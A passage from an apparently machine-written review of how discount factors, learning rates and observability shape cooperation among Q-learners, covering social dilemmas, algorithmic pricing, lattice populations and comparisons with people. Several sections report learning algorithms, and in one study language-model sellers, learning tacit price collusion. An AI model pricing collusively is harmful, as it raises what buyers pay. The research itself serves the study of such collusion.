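| Roles indistinguishable | Rewards quickly settled at an even score |

When the players cannot tell the roles apart, each has a single probability of choosing left. Suppose player 2 favours left. If player 1 also chooses left more than half the time, the swapping rule makes it the kicker more often than the keeper. A kicker loses by choosing the same side as the keeper, so choosing left earns player 1 less on balance, which pushes it back towards choosing left half the time. If it chooses left less than half the time, it is mostly the keeper and gains by choosing left more often. Once it chooses left exactly half the time, the players hold each role equally often, and whatever player 2 gains from its bias in one role it loses in the other.

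The rewards settled well before the policies did. When the rewards settled, player 2 still favoured left, and its policy moved slowly towards an even split without reaching it in 1,000 updates. If player 1 could see its role, it could exploit this bias by jumping left as the keeper and shooting right as the kicker. As in the uncertain social dilemma, the good outcome depends on both players being equally uninformed.

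This game doesn't show an advantage of myopia either. With only one possible observation, γ cancels out, as it does for a stateless learner, so the completely uninformed players would have behaved identically at γ = 0. A lower γ would probably not have stabilised the fully informed players. At β′ = 200, the stability condition for fully observed play requires a learning rate of at most about 0.0002 near the equilibrium, whatever γ is, and Barfuss and Mann used a rate 25 times as high.

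### Information about a changing environment

Hiding the state helped in both of these games, but evolutionary models suggest that this is unusual. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations that know the state of their environment with populations that do not. In the model, two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 1.8 in a good state or 1.3 in a poor one. Players copy the strategies of others who earn more, and they make mistakes in 1% of their moves.

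In one version, any defection in the good state leads to the poor state for one round, and then the good state returns automatically. Informed populations consistently learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected.

The difference arises because players who know the state can punish a defection for longer. Without that information, the only candidate for sustaining cooperation is Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but a defector gains 1 and then loses only 0.8 in one round of mutual defection, so defecting is worthwhile. Informed players can use a harsher version of this strategy. They defect in the poor state, defect again when the good state returns, and cooperate once in the poor state before resuming normal cooperation. The defector gains 1 but loses 2.1 over these three rounds.

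A small change to the environment reversed the result. In the second version, the players leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperates there. After a defection, two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players defect together for a round, which keeps them in the poor state, and then have to cooperate there for a round at the lower benefit. These extra rounds prolong the punishment even if the players don't know the state, and the defector loses 1.3 in total. Populations cooperated whether or not players knew the state, but somewhat more when they didn't. Informed players drifted towards strategies slightly different from Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and some of these let defectors spread.

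Kleshnina and colleagues then examined all 64 games of this type in which the players' moves fully determine the next state. When payoffs barely influenced which strategies players copied, information increased cooperation in 16 games, reduced it in 16 and made no difference in 32. When payoffs had more influence, information helped in a clear majority of the games where it had any effect, and ignorance helped substantially in only two. Information also helped in most of 46,656 games with random transitions.

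Ignorance can have a larger effect when a damaged environment recovers slowly. In one such game, mutual cooperation had only a 20% chance per round of restoring the good state. Uninformed players used Win-Stay Lose-Shift almost all the time. Informed players tended to switch to a variant that cooperates after mutual cooperation only if the state is good, which defectors could exploit.

These players value all future rounds equally, so the simulations do not directly test the effect of γ. A best-reply calculation can add discounting to the first two games. The harsher strategy in the first game and Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the second both require γ above about 0.82. In the first game, Win-Stay Lose-Shift without information fails at every γ, because the defector loses less from its one round of punishment than they gain by defecting, even without discounting. Short-sighted players have no advantage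 in either game when they cannot see the state.

### Reputations that partners do not always see

Cooperation can require more patience when observation is poor. Geng and colleagues consider a population in which players meet changing partners in a donation game. Players get a good reputation for cooperating and a bad one for defecting. A player sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. The discriminator strategy cooperates with partners who appear good and defects against those who appear bad.

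Suppose everyone else is a discriminator. Defecting on a good partner saves c now but gives the player a bad reputation in its next encounter. The next partner notices with probability q and then withholds the benefit b. The expected discounted loss is γqb, so cooperation is stable only if

γq > c/b.

For b/c = 3, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Probability of seeing the reputation, q | Lowest γ for cooperation | Planning horizon |
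|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.3 | 1.11 (impossible) | None is long enough |

Halving q, the chance that a partner sees the reputation, doubles the minimum γ. If q is below one third, even the most patient learners cannot sustain cooperation this way. In simulations with 100 learners, b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, the population moved from constant defection to the discriminator strategy. The minimum γ for these settings is 0.22, so the simulations did not test values of γ near the minimum.

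The condition also depends on a restriction that Geng and colleagues imposed: players had to defect against partners who appeared bad and could learn only how to treat those who appeared good. Without it, a player would weigh the same payoffs with every partner, because cooperating costs c and protects a reputation worth γqb whoever receives the help. Above the threshold, the player would cooperate with bad partners too, so defection would go unpunished. Tit-for-Tat fails for the same reason. More elaborate reputation rules avoid the problem by letting players defect against bad partners without harming their own reputations, but Geng and colleagues derive the thresholds for these rules only for nearly perfect observation.

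Here the hidden information is what a player did, whereas in the uncertain social dilemma it was the current payoffs. Hiding past behaviour weakens punishment, because partners cannot respond to a defection they do not see. Patient players can tolerate this better because they give more weight to the punishments that do occur.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unequal information, using a model of price competition. Two sellers keep prices high by threatening to return permanently to competitive prices if either undercuts the other. If one seller has poor access to market data, it cannot reliably detect a price cut, so its threat is less credible and collusion requires more patience. In experiments with language models as sellers, two patient sellers with equal information charged about 22% more than the competitive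 price. When one had less access to its competitor's past prices, the markup fell to 7%. These sellers followed written instructions about their time horizon and did not learn Q-values, so the experiments support the direction of the effect but not a particular threshold for γ.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves a related theorem about learning firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms remember enough past rounds, have a high enough γ and observe the market with little enough noise, collusion is inevitable in the long run under suitable learning settings. The theorem shows only that these conditions are sufficient, so it does not rule out collusion among less patient or less well-informed firms.

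### Varying γ and observation together

Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. They used the same payoffs as in Iris and Jerry's game, where defecting always gains 0.2, but let each learner see only one player's last move instead of both. They measured cooperation across values of α and γ for three arrangements, with 100 runs at each point and ε = 0.01.

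| What the learners see | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Each sees the other's last move | None at any α and γ tested |
| Each sees its own last move | About 80% in the best region, mostly at low α and high γ |
| Both see the same player's last move | About 80% in a wider region, including moderate γ at low α |

None of the three maps shows an advantage for myopic learners. What the learners observed changed how much patience was necessary, and a moderate γ was enough when both saw the same player's move and α was small.

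When each learner sees only the other's last move, the only conditional strategies are Tit-for-Tat and its reverse. Neither is a strict best reply to itself, which helps explain why raising γ did not produce cooperation.

Cooperation is harder to explain between learners that see only their own moves. If Jerry's choice depends only on his own last move, Iris can defect without affecting what he does next. With correct estimates, both would therefore defect at every γ, so their cooperation must depend on wrong estimates, as it does among stateless learners.

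Iris probably errs because she makes the same observation after defecting alone as after mutual defection. If her past defections were mostly followed by mutual defection, she will expect a bad future whenever she defects, even if Jerry would keep cooperating. A high γ gives this mistaken forecast more weight. The robot in the hall also erred by blending different situations, but its forecast was too optimistic and lowered its reward. Iris's forecast is too pessimistic about defection, which helps both players as long as Jerry makes the same mistake.

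When both learners see only Iris's last move, Jerry can respond to her defections but she cannot respond directly to his. Zheng and colleagues found that the learner in Jerry's position repeatedly exploited the other, which kept cooperating for a while because its estimates still reflected earlier cooperation. The exploited learner then learned to defect, and the exploiter returned to cooperation once exploitation no longer raised its reward. Each episode made the exploited learner less willing to cooperate after its own defections, until cooperation collapsed and the pair had to rebuild it. Still, learners with this unequal view reached full cooperation about ten times faster than those that each saw their own last move. They also cooperated more often when the gain from defecting was above 0.26, and less often when it was smaller.

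A larger simulation supports the same conclusion. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied how many neighbours each learner in a grid played with and observed. They found almost no cooperation when γ was 0.7 or below, regardless of the number of neighbours.

These experiments limit what learners know about one another's moves. No published experiment appears to vary both γ and the visibility of the environment's state among several learners. Barfuss and Mann conclude more generally that learning with partial observability calls for more exploration and a lower γ, but they used a single value of γ in each of their two games, so the support for a lower γ comes from their single-learner navigation task. A direct test could use their uncertain social dilemma but let the players' moves influence which game comes next. γ could then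 affect whether the learners cooperate, because their future would depend on what they do.

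## Evidence from pricing algorithms and comparisons with people

Firms that sell similar products face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Cooperation in this game harms buyers, who are outside it and pay the higher prices. Economists can calculate the competitive and monopoly profits in advance, so they can measure where learning algorithms' profits fall between the two. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that many countries' laws prohibit price-fixing when firms communicate, but not when each firm keeps prices high simply because it expects retaliation for cutting them.

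### The standard simulated market

Most of this research builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published in 2020. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, restate the setup. Each of two firms pays 1 to produce a unit. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

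units, and the same formula with the prices swapped gives firm 2's sales. The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. In the competitive equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each product. If firms could choose only between these two prices, their profits would form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

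| A firm's profit | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

With more prices available, the best way to undercut a rival at 1.92 is to charge about 1.66, which earns 0.412. Punishing this with one round of competitive prices deters it if γ is above about 0.65, and returning permanently to competitive prices deters it if γ is above about 0.39. Prices only slightly above the competitive level can be sustained at a much lower γ, because undercutting them gains very little.

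Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learner that remembered both firms' last prices. Each firm could choose from 15 prices, so its learner distinguished 225 situations and kept 3,375 Q-values. The baseline learning rate was α = 0.15 and the discount factor was γ = 0.95. The exploration rate started at 100% and fell to about 2% after a million rounds. The learners often settled on prices above the competitive level. If one firm cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

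The collusion index puts such results on a common scale. It equals the firms' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. It is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome.

### Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.95

Eschenbaum and Meylahn kept α and the exploration schedule at these values and varied γ across 1,800 runs of a million rounds each.

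| γ | Planning horizon (rounds) | Runs | Mean collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 200 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 500 | 0.65 |

The index barely changes up to γ = 0.5 and then rises steeply, which fits the threshold of 0.65 for brief punishment. These learners use ε-greedy exploration, so more random play cannot explain the pattern.

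An index of 0.20 at γ = 0.1 probably doesn't indicate collusion. It corresponds to both firms charging one or two steps of the price grid above 1.47. When both charge one step above 1.47, a firm that cuts its price by a step gains less than 0.1%, which noisy estimates can easily miss.

To compare the learned strategies, Eschenbaum and Meylahn froze the Q-tables of each pair of learners and traced which prices would follow every possible pair of last prices. At low γ, many price pairs led straight to the final outcome, as they would if firms charged the competitive price regardless of past prices. At high γ, play more often passed through a punishment first. Among runs with γ = 0.95 and an index above 0.8, play starting from nearly any other price pair typically passed through the same single pair before returning to the final outcome. This resembles the brief punishment of Win-Stay Lose-Shift.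 Permanent punishment, as under Grim Trigger, hardly ever appeared.

These strategies worked only between learners that had trained together. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired policies from different runs at γ = 0.95 and allowed no further learning, the mean index fell from 0.65 to 0.14.

The effect of γ also appeared with decentralized Q-learning, which updates strategies after batches of rounds. In 600 runs with five prices, the mean index rose from −0.03 at γ = 0.1 to 0.56 at γ = 0.9. However, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, note that Calvano and colleagues found that collusion increased with γ only when γ was already fairly high.

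### When firms choose their own settings

In the experiments above, both firms used the same γ and α. Competing firms would each choose the settings that earn them the most given their rival's settings, so choosing these parameters is itself a game.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated this game with ten possible values each for α, ε and γ, which gave each firm 1,000 settings to choose from. They tested all one million pairings. Their market was simpler than the standard one. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 6, production cost nothing, and the firm with the lower price served every customer. Each pair of Q-learners competed for 40,000 rounds, and a firm's payoff was its average profit across all rounds, including those in which it explored.

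The game had a single equilibrium, in which both firms chose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22. Prices fluctuated, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. In every pairing where neither firm could earn more without reducing the other's profit, one firm learned fast, explored often and had a high γ, while the other learned slowly, explored little, had a low γ and earned more.

Exploration may partly explain why a low γ is advantageous in this game. At ε = 0.278, at least one of the two firms departs from its highest-ranked price in about 42% of rounds, which makes long-range forecasts unreliable.

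Carissimo and colleagues also judged the settings by the learners' final policies, which excluded losses from exploration during training. The equilibrium then moved to γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.44. Whether a firm should choose a farsighted learner therefore depends heavily on whether it bears the losses from the learner's mistakes during training.

They conclude that prices become highly collusive only if designers coordinate their settings, which regulators could treat as explicit collusion. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. First, the learners saw only their rival's last price. In the prisoner's dilemma, Zheng and colleagues found no cooperation at any α and γ they tested when learners saw only their opponent's last move. Second, ε was constant in every available setting, so the simulations cannot show that firms would reject the declining exploration that Calvano and colleagues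 used.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that collusion can survive when firms choose their policies and learning rates strategically. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard market with γ = 0.95, then let each firm choose a type of trained policy and a learning rate for adapting it to a new rival. Some policies that had colluded with their training partner were easy to exploit, while others also did well against a rival that played the best reply to them. The firms then competed for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

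When both firms had costs of 1, the game had more than one equilibrium. In one, both firms chose exploitable policies with α = 0.5, and the collusion index reached about 0.7. In another, they randomised between that choice and robust policies with α = 0.05 or 0.005, and the index was about 0.5. Firms that started with an exploitable policy needed a high α to respond to a hostile rival, while firms that started with a robust policy did better with a low α, which largely preserved what they had learned.

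Collusion weakened when the firms competed for fewer rounds or started with pessimistic Q-values. It did not persist when one firm had costs of 1 and the other 0.8, because the lower-cost firm gained more by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but they gave both firms the same learning settings.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they let firms choose different things. Luo and colleagues fix γ at 0.95 and treat training as free. They show that collusion can survive when firms choose α and a starting policy, but they don't test what would happen if firms could also choose γ.

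### Pricing learners without a discount factor

When prices change often, a discount factor that works well for a learning algorithm can imply that a firm places absurdly little value on future profits. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) calculates that a learner with γ = 0.99 and half-hour pricing periods weights profits a year away at about 10⁻⁷⁷. Discounting profits by 5% a year would instead require γ ≈ 0.999997, which means a planning horizon of about 340,000 rounds. Unnormalised Q-values would then be large enough to cause numerical problems.

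Frick avoids the problem with learners that maximise average profit per round. Their Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r − r̄ + V(s′)],

where r is the profit from the current round, r̄ is the long-run average profit, V(s′) is the value of the next situation, and E denotes the expected value. The learner estimates r̄ as it plays. Subtracting r̄ from each round's profit leaves only temporary gains and losses, so the total can stay finite without discounting.

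Average profit also ranks policies clearly when the learner uses a neural network, because the long-run average gives each policy one number. A network cannot represent every possible policy. Among those it can represent, one may have the highest discounted value in some situations and another in others, in which case no single policy is best by discounted value.

In 100 simulated duopolies, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, the collusion index ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6, with a mean of about 0.3. According to Frick, Q-learners need about a million rounds to converge. But the new learners also used neural networks, continuous prices and exploration that varied by situation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speed came from dropping γ.

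An index of 0.3 is also weak evidence of coordination, because firms that set prices at random across the permitted range would score about 0.4. Frick therefore tested whether undercutting was profitable. In 36% of the tests, a firm that undercut its rival for one round gained nothing or lost money. In these cases, the rival punished the price cut, and prices then gradually recovered. Most of the profitable price cuts gained only hundredths of a percent. But undercutting was already unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 rounds, when prices were close to competitive, so the 36% figure alone is not evidence that firms had learned to punish price cuts.

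### Q-learners compared with people

Experimenters cannot set how much people care about the future, so in laboratory versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma they end the game at random. After each round, another follows with probability γ. A game lasts 2 rounds on average at γ = 0.5 and 20 at γ = 0.95. For a risk-neutral player, this gives the same incentives as a discount factor of γ.

Kasberger and colleagues compared people and Q-learners in twelve such games. A player earned 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The human data came partly from earlier studies and partly from new sessions with 240 participants. The learners had one round of memory, α = 0.15 and exploration that declined over time. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of learners for each game and measured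 cooperation after training. The table shows cooperation rates for learners first, then people.

| γ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. On average, people cooperated 54% of the time and learners 25%. But both groups generally cooperated more as γ and R rose, and their cooperation rates have a correlation of about 0.87.

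The learners had an advantage in this comparison because they trained for at least 100 million rounds before anyone measured their behaviour, while the human rates include the rounds in which people were still learning. But people had the advantage of coming to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience in cooperating, while the learners started with none.

Learners that explored fifty times as much responded more sharply to γ. With R = 40, they did not cooperate at γ = 0.5 or 0.75, but cooperated in about 20% of rounds at 0.9 and 85% at 0.95, slightly more than people. With R = 32, 92% of them chose All-Defect even at γ = 0.95. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is not an equilibrium in this game at any γ, because a player who defects against it gains 18 and then loses only 7 in the single round of punishment. Kasberger and colleagues regard it as an equilibrium, so they find the high rate of All-Defect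 surprising.

People and learners also used different strategies. When γ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, between 83% and 95% of people used variants of Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger. Learners more often used Win-Stay Lose-Shift or the alternating strategy, which cooperates only after mutual defection. With R = 48, the share of learners using the alternating strategy rose from 56% at γ = 0.9 to 64% at γ = 0.95, which helps explain why cooperation fell from 66% to 60%.

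In the games with high γ and R, about 70% of these learners chose All-Defect at α = 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher learning rates. Ding and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their learners never stopped exploring during training. Here, the learners updated each Q-value only about 20 times through random exploration. After 20 updates, an old estimate still has a weight of 36% in the current value at α = 0.05, but only 4% at α = 0.15. Exploration may therefore have ended before the slow learners could correct their early estimates.

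Cooperation also depended on how learners were paired. In the main experiment, each learner kept the same partner throughout, whereas people met new partners between games. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within groups of ten learners, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Grim Trigger then became the main cooperative strategy, so learners' tendency to adopt more forgiving strategies partly reflects the fact that researchers usually train them with a fixed partner.

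### Predicting human cooperation from Q-learners

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Maximilian Schaefer asked whether a rule that predicts when Q-learners cooperate also works for people. The rule imagines a population that chooses between Grim Trigger and All-Defect. Let p be the share of Grim Trigger players at which both strategies earn the same. Above p the population moves towards cooperation, and below p it moves towards defection. Schaefer compares the strength of the two pulls, which gives the ratio

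(1 − p)³(1 + p) / [p³(2 − p)].

In simulations with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1, cooperative strategies began to appear when this ratio approached γ/(1 − γ) times a correction for α and ε. For people, Schaefer drops the correction, so the critical value is 1 at γ = 0.5, 3 at γ = 0.75 and 9 at γ = 0.9.

For example, with the payoffs used by Kasberger and colleagues, R = 40 and γ = 0.5 give a p of 0.72 and a ratio of about 0.08, far below the critical value of 1. At γ = 0.75, p falls to 0.27 and the ratio rises to about 14, well above 3. Human cooperation rose from 21% in the first game to 60% in the second. Learners in the same games still hardly cooperated at γ = 0.75, but their exploration faded over time, whereas Schaefer's learners explored at a constant rate.

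Schaefer tested the rule on many laboratory experiments and found that it predicted where human cooperation emerged. Correlations between the cooperation rates of people and Q-learners were above 0.8. This supports using Q-learners to predict which games encourage more cooperation, but a high correlation gives little information about the level of cooperation or the strategies behind it, as the data from Kasberger and colleagues show.

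### From simulations to real markets

Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is the lack of knowledge about the pricing algorithms companies actually use. Nobody can therefore say which values of α and γ are typical, or whether companies' algorithms have these parameters at all. Deployed systems may also keep learning, randomise prices or use information about demand that the simulated learners lack. The standard simulated market has stable demand, constant costs and no new competitors. Two-action games such as the prisoner's dilemma leave out even more, including the choice of how far to raise a price or how harshly to punish a rival.

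The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Frick, Assad and others found that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took about two years, or about 17,500 rounds if prices change once an hour. At that rate, Frick's learners would need almost six years to complete their 50,000 rounds, and the standard Q-learners would need more than a century.

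The stations' algorithms therefore probably did not learn to collude from scratch, as the simulated ones do. They may have been trained in advance, learned by a faster method, or reacted to rivals' prices by fixed rules. Data on prices and margins cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not show how changing γ or α would affect what drivers pay.

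## Evidence from populations, networks and deep reinforcement learning

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperate most when α is low and γ is high. The same settings may not help in a population, where each player has several partners who are all learning, and one defection has less effect on how they respond. Most researchers test this on a square lattice, a grid on which each player makes one move per round and plays it against its four nearest neighbours. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so players at the edges also have four neighbours.

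### Learners with reputations

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 10,000 Q-learners on a lattice. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, mutual defection gave 0, and defecting gave a player 0.42 more than cooperating, whatever its neighbour did. Each learner saw how many of the five players in its neighbourhood, including itself, had cooperated in the last round. The researchers fixed exploration at 1% and varied α and γ from 0.02 to 0.98. Players cooperated only when α was small and γ was large.

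This matches the two-player results, but these learners were not simply maximising their own payoffs. Each player had a reputation between 0 and 1, which rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected. A learner's reward was a weighted average of its own payoff and its neighbours' payoffs, and the weight on the neighbours' payoffs was their average reputation, r. If defecting gains a player g, then cooperating lowers the first part of its reward by (1 − r)g and raises the second by r(1 + g)/4. Cooperating therefore gives a higher immediate reward when

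r > 4g/(1 + 5g).

At g = 0.42, this threshold is 0.54. Among neighbours with good reputations, even a fully myopic learner does better by cooperating, so cooperation can last without patience. A high γ may still help the population build good reputations, because they start at 0.5 on average, just below the threshold.

A model without reputations shows how much the altered reward matters. Ku and colleagues used the same kind of payoffs and the same standard settings (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01), but players gained only 0.1 by defecting. Even with the best number of neighbours, players typically cooperated for about 6 rounds and then defected for about 15, so they cooperated roughly 30% of the time. With reputations, populations could reach full cooperation even when players gained 0.42 by defecting.

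Reputation can also affect how often learners explore. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, studied 40,000 learners playing a weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, defecting on a cooperator gave the defector 1.6, and every other outcome gave 0. Each learner saw only its own last move and had a reputation from 0 to 100.

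The researchers tested two mechanisms. Under adaptive exploration, learners with worse reputations than their neighbours explore more. With a baseline rate of 2%, a learner 50 points below its neighbours' average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above explores 0.3% of the time. Under asymmetric scoring, players with low reputations gain extra points for cooperating, and players with high reputations lose extra points for defecting.

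Li and colleagues varied α and γ from 0.1 to 0.9 with neither mechanism, with each alone and with both. A low α and a high γ generally favoured cooperation in all four versions, but with both mechanisms cooperation stayed high at every combination.

Reputation made up 60% of the reward in these simulations, so a patient player could gain from cooperating even if nobody retaliated. Under ordinary scoring, cooperating instead of defecting leaves a player's reputation 2 points higher. This adds 0.077 to its reward in the current round and in every later round until its reputation reaches the end of the scale. If one neighbour cooperates, defecting gains 0.24 immediately. Cooperating is then worth more if 0.077/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.24, which means γ > 0.68. If asymmetric scoring triples the relevant gains and losses, the difference in reputation is 4 points and the threshold falls to 0.36. This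 may be one reason cooperation became less sensitive to γ.

Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which reputation affected exploration but not rewards. Adaptive exploration still increased cooperation, but they did not repeat the sweep over α and γ for this version.

### Why the best γ can be below 1

In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), learners also played a weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, saw only their own last move and received a reward that combined payoff with reputation. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate γ. With α = 0.1 and a 60% weight on reputation, groups of cooperators stayed small at γ = 0.6, grew largest at γ = 0.9 and were smaller again at γ = 1. The researchers argue that when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, they obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

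The decline near γ = 1 may come from unfinished learning rather than patience. The learners' update rule does not multiply rewards by 1 − γ, so at γ = 1 their Q-values grow without limit. Just below 1, the values settle very slowly. A learner that keeps repeating one action at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999 needs about 7,000 updates to halve the error in its estimate. Zhao and colleagues excluded γ = 1 from their own sweep as a degenerate case.

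The upper limit on reputation also makes patience less useful. Suppose a player with the maximum score has four cooperating neighbours, and defecting on a cooperator yields a payoff of 1.05. The player gains 0.019 by defecting once and loses 0.006 through the lower score. It regains the lost point the next time it cooperates, so there is no lasting loss for a high γ to magnify.

A discount factor of γ = 0.9 is fairly farsighted, so the result limits the advice to value the future but does not reverse it. Du and colleagues also report that an intermediate α is best, but the lowest value they compared was α = 0, at which agents learn nothing. Cooperation was higher at α = 0.1 than at 0.3, which still favours slow learning.

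### When many neighbours make fast learning better

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 in a population of 2,500 learners. Cooperation needed a γ above 0.7 at every neighbourhood size. At γ = 0.9, raising α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones.

The researchers attribute this reversal to too few samples. A learner distinguishes situations by how many neighbours cooperated, so a learner with three neighbours has 4 situations and one with twelve has 13. Many of the 13 rarely occur. If each of the twelve neighbours independently cooperates 10% of the time, exactly six cooperate in about 980 of the simulation's 2 million rounds. At ε = 0.01, the learner tries its lower-ranked action in only about five of those rounds. After five updates, the random starting value still makes up 59% of the estimate at α = 0.1, but only 3% at α =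 0.5.

With three neighbours that each cooperate 30% of the time, all three cooperate in 54,000 rounds, and the learner tries its lower-ranked action about 270 times in those rounds. The starting value therefore hardly matters at either learning rate, and a low α has the advantage of averaging over more experience. The simulations by Zhao and colleagues show the same lack of samples. In populations that ended up defecting, the Q-values for situations with three or more cooperators mostly reflected their random starting values.

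Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours on the lattice. Ku and colleagues also tested scale-free networks, in which a few players, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. There, players with four neighbours cooperated most, while hubs almost always defected. By contrast, hubs tend to sustain cooperation in many models where players imitate successful neighbours.

The researchers conclude that too much information makes good decisions harder to learn. However, every additional neighbour was also an additional opponent. When each player has twelve neighbours, one player's defection changes the share of cooperators that each neighbour sees by at most one twelfth, so the neighbours may respond less to it. An experiment in which players faced twelve opponents but observed only three would help separate the two explanations.

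### Fast, myopic learners in a public goods game

In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), five simulated stateless softmax learners in a public goods game cooperated most with a high α and a low γ. With these settings, they contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Contributing cost a player 1 and gave every member of the group, including the contributor, 0.9. Each player therefore lost 0.1 by contributing, but earned 3.5 if everyone contributed.

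Stateless learners cannot take later retaliation into account, so with correct estimates they would value defecting 0.1 more than contributing. At the experiment's intensity of choice, β = 2, they would contribute 45% of the time. To contribute 85% of the time, a learner would have to value contributing about 0.9 more than defecting, so the high rate suggests that the learners' estimates were wrong.

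The cause is probably the same as in pairs of stateless learners, which compare values learned in different periods. With a high α, the estimates for both actions closely follow recent rounds, which could help the group move towards contributing together.

In this experiment, a high γ also makes the unnormalised Q-values larger while β stays the same, so learners may settle on whichever action they favour early on. Mintz and Fu warn that large rewards can stop learners from exploring enough. They also say that a high γ or a low α may be better in other games, so their result is evidence that these settings are not always better, but not that they are always worse.

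### How much independent evidence there is

Zheng and colleagues report in their review that α and γ have similar effects in other games. In a trust game, one player can give money to another, who receives a multiple of that amount and can return some or keep it all. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Trust and fair division were most common when learners had a low α and a high γ, and both patterns also appeared in populations arranged along a line.

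However, these studies share authors with the work of Zhao and colleagues, Ku and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues. Their models also use tabular Q-learning, often with the same standard settings. Together they are best treated as one line of evidence, which shows that the pattern recurs across games for tabular Q-learners.

The models of Li and colleagues and of Du and colleagues come from other research groups, but they share a game, a form of memory and a reward for reputation. Together they add a second line of evidence, though it reveals little about learners that care only about their own payoffs. The lattice experiments by Ku and colleagues test such learners more directly. Their results clearly support a high γ, but support a low α only in small neighbourhoods.

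### Patience and aggression in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-table with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations the learner has never met. This lets researchers study games in which cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions rather than a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two such games, Gathering and Wolfpack, in which two learners move around a grid and see only the part near them.

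In Gathering, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and the apples regrow after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits earn no direct reward, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers measured aggression by the rate of firing.

In Wolfpack, the learners are two wolves chasing prey. When one catches it, each wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Catching the prey alone counts as defection.

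A higher γ led to more defection in both games. In Gathering, it increased aggression except when apples were too abundant for one player to collect them all, because removing the other player then had no benefit.

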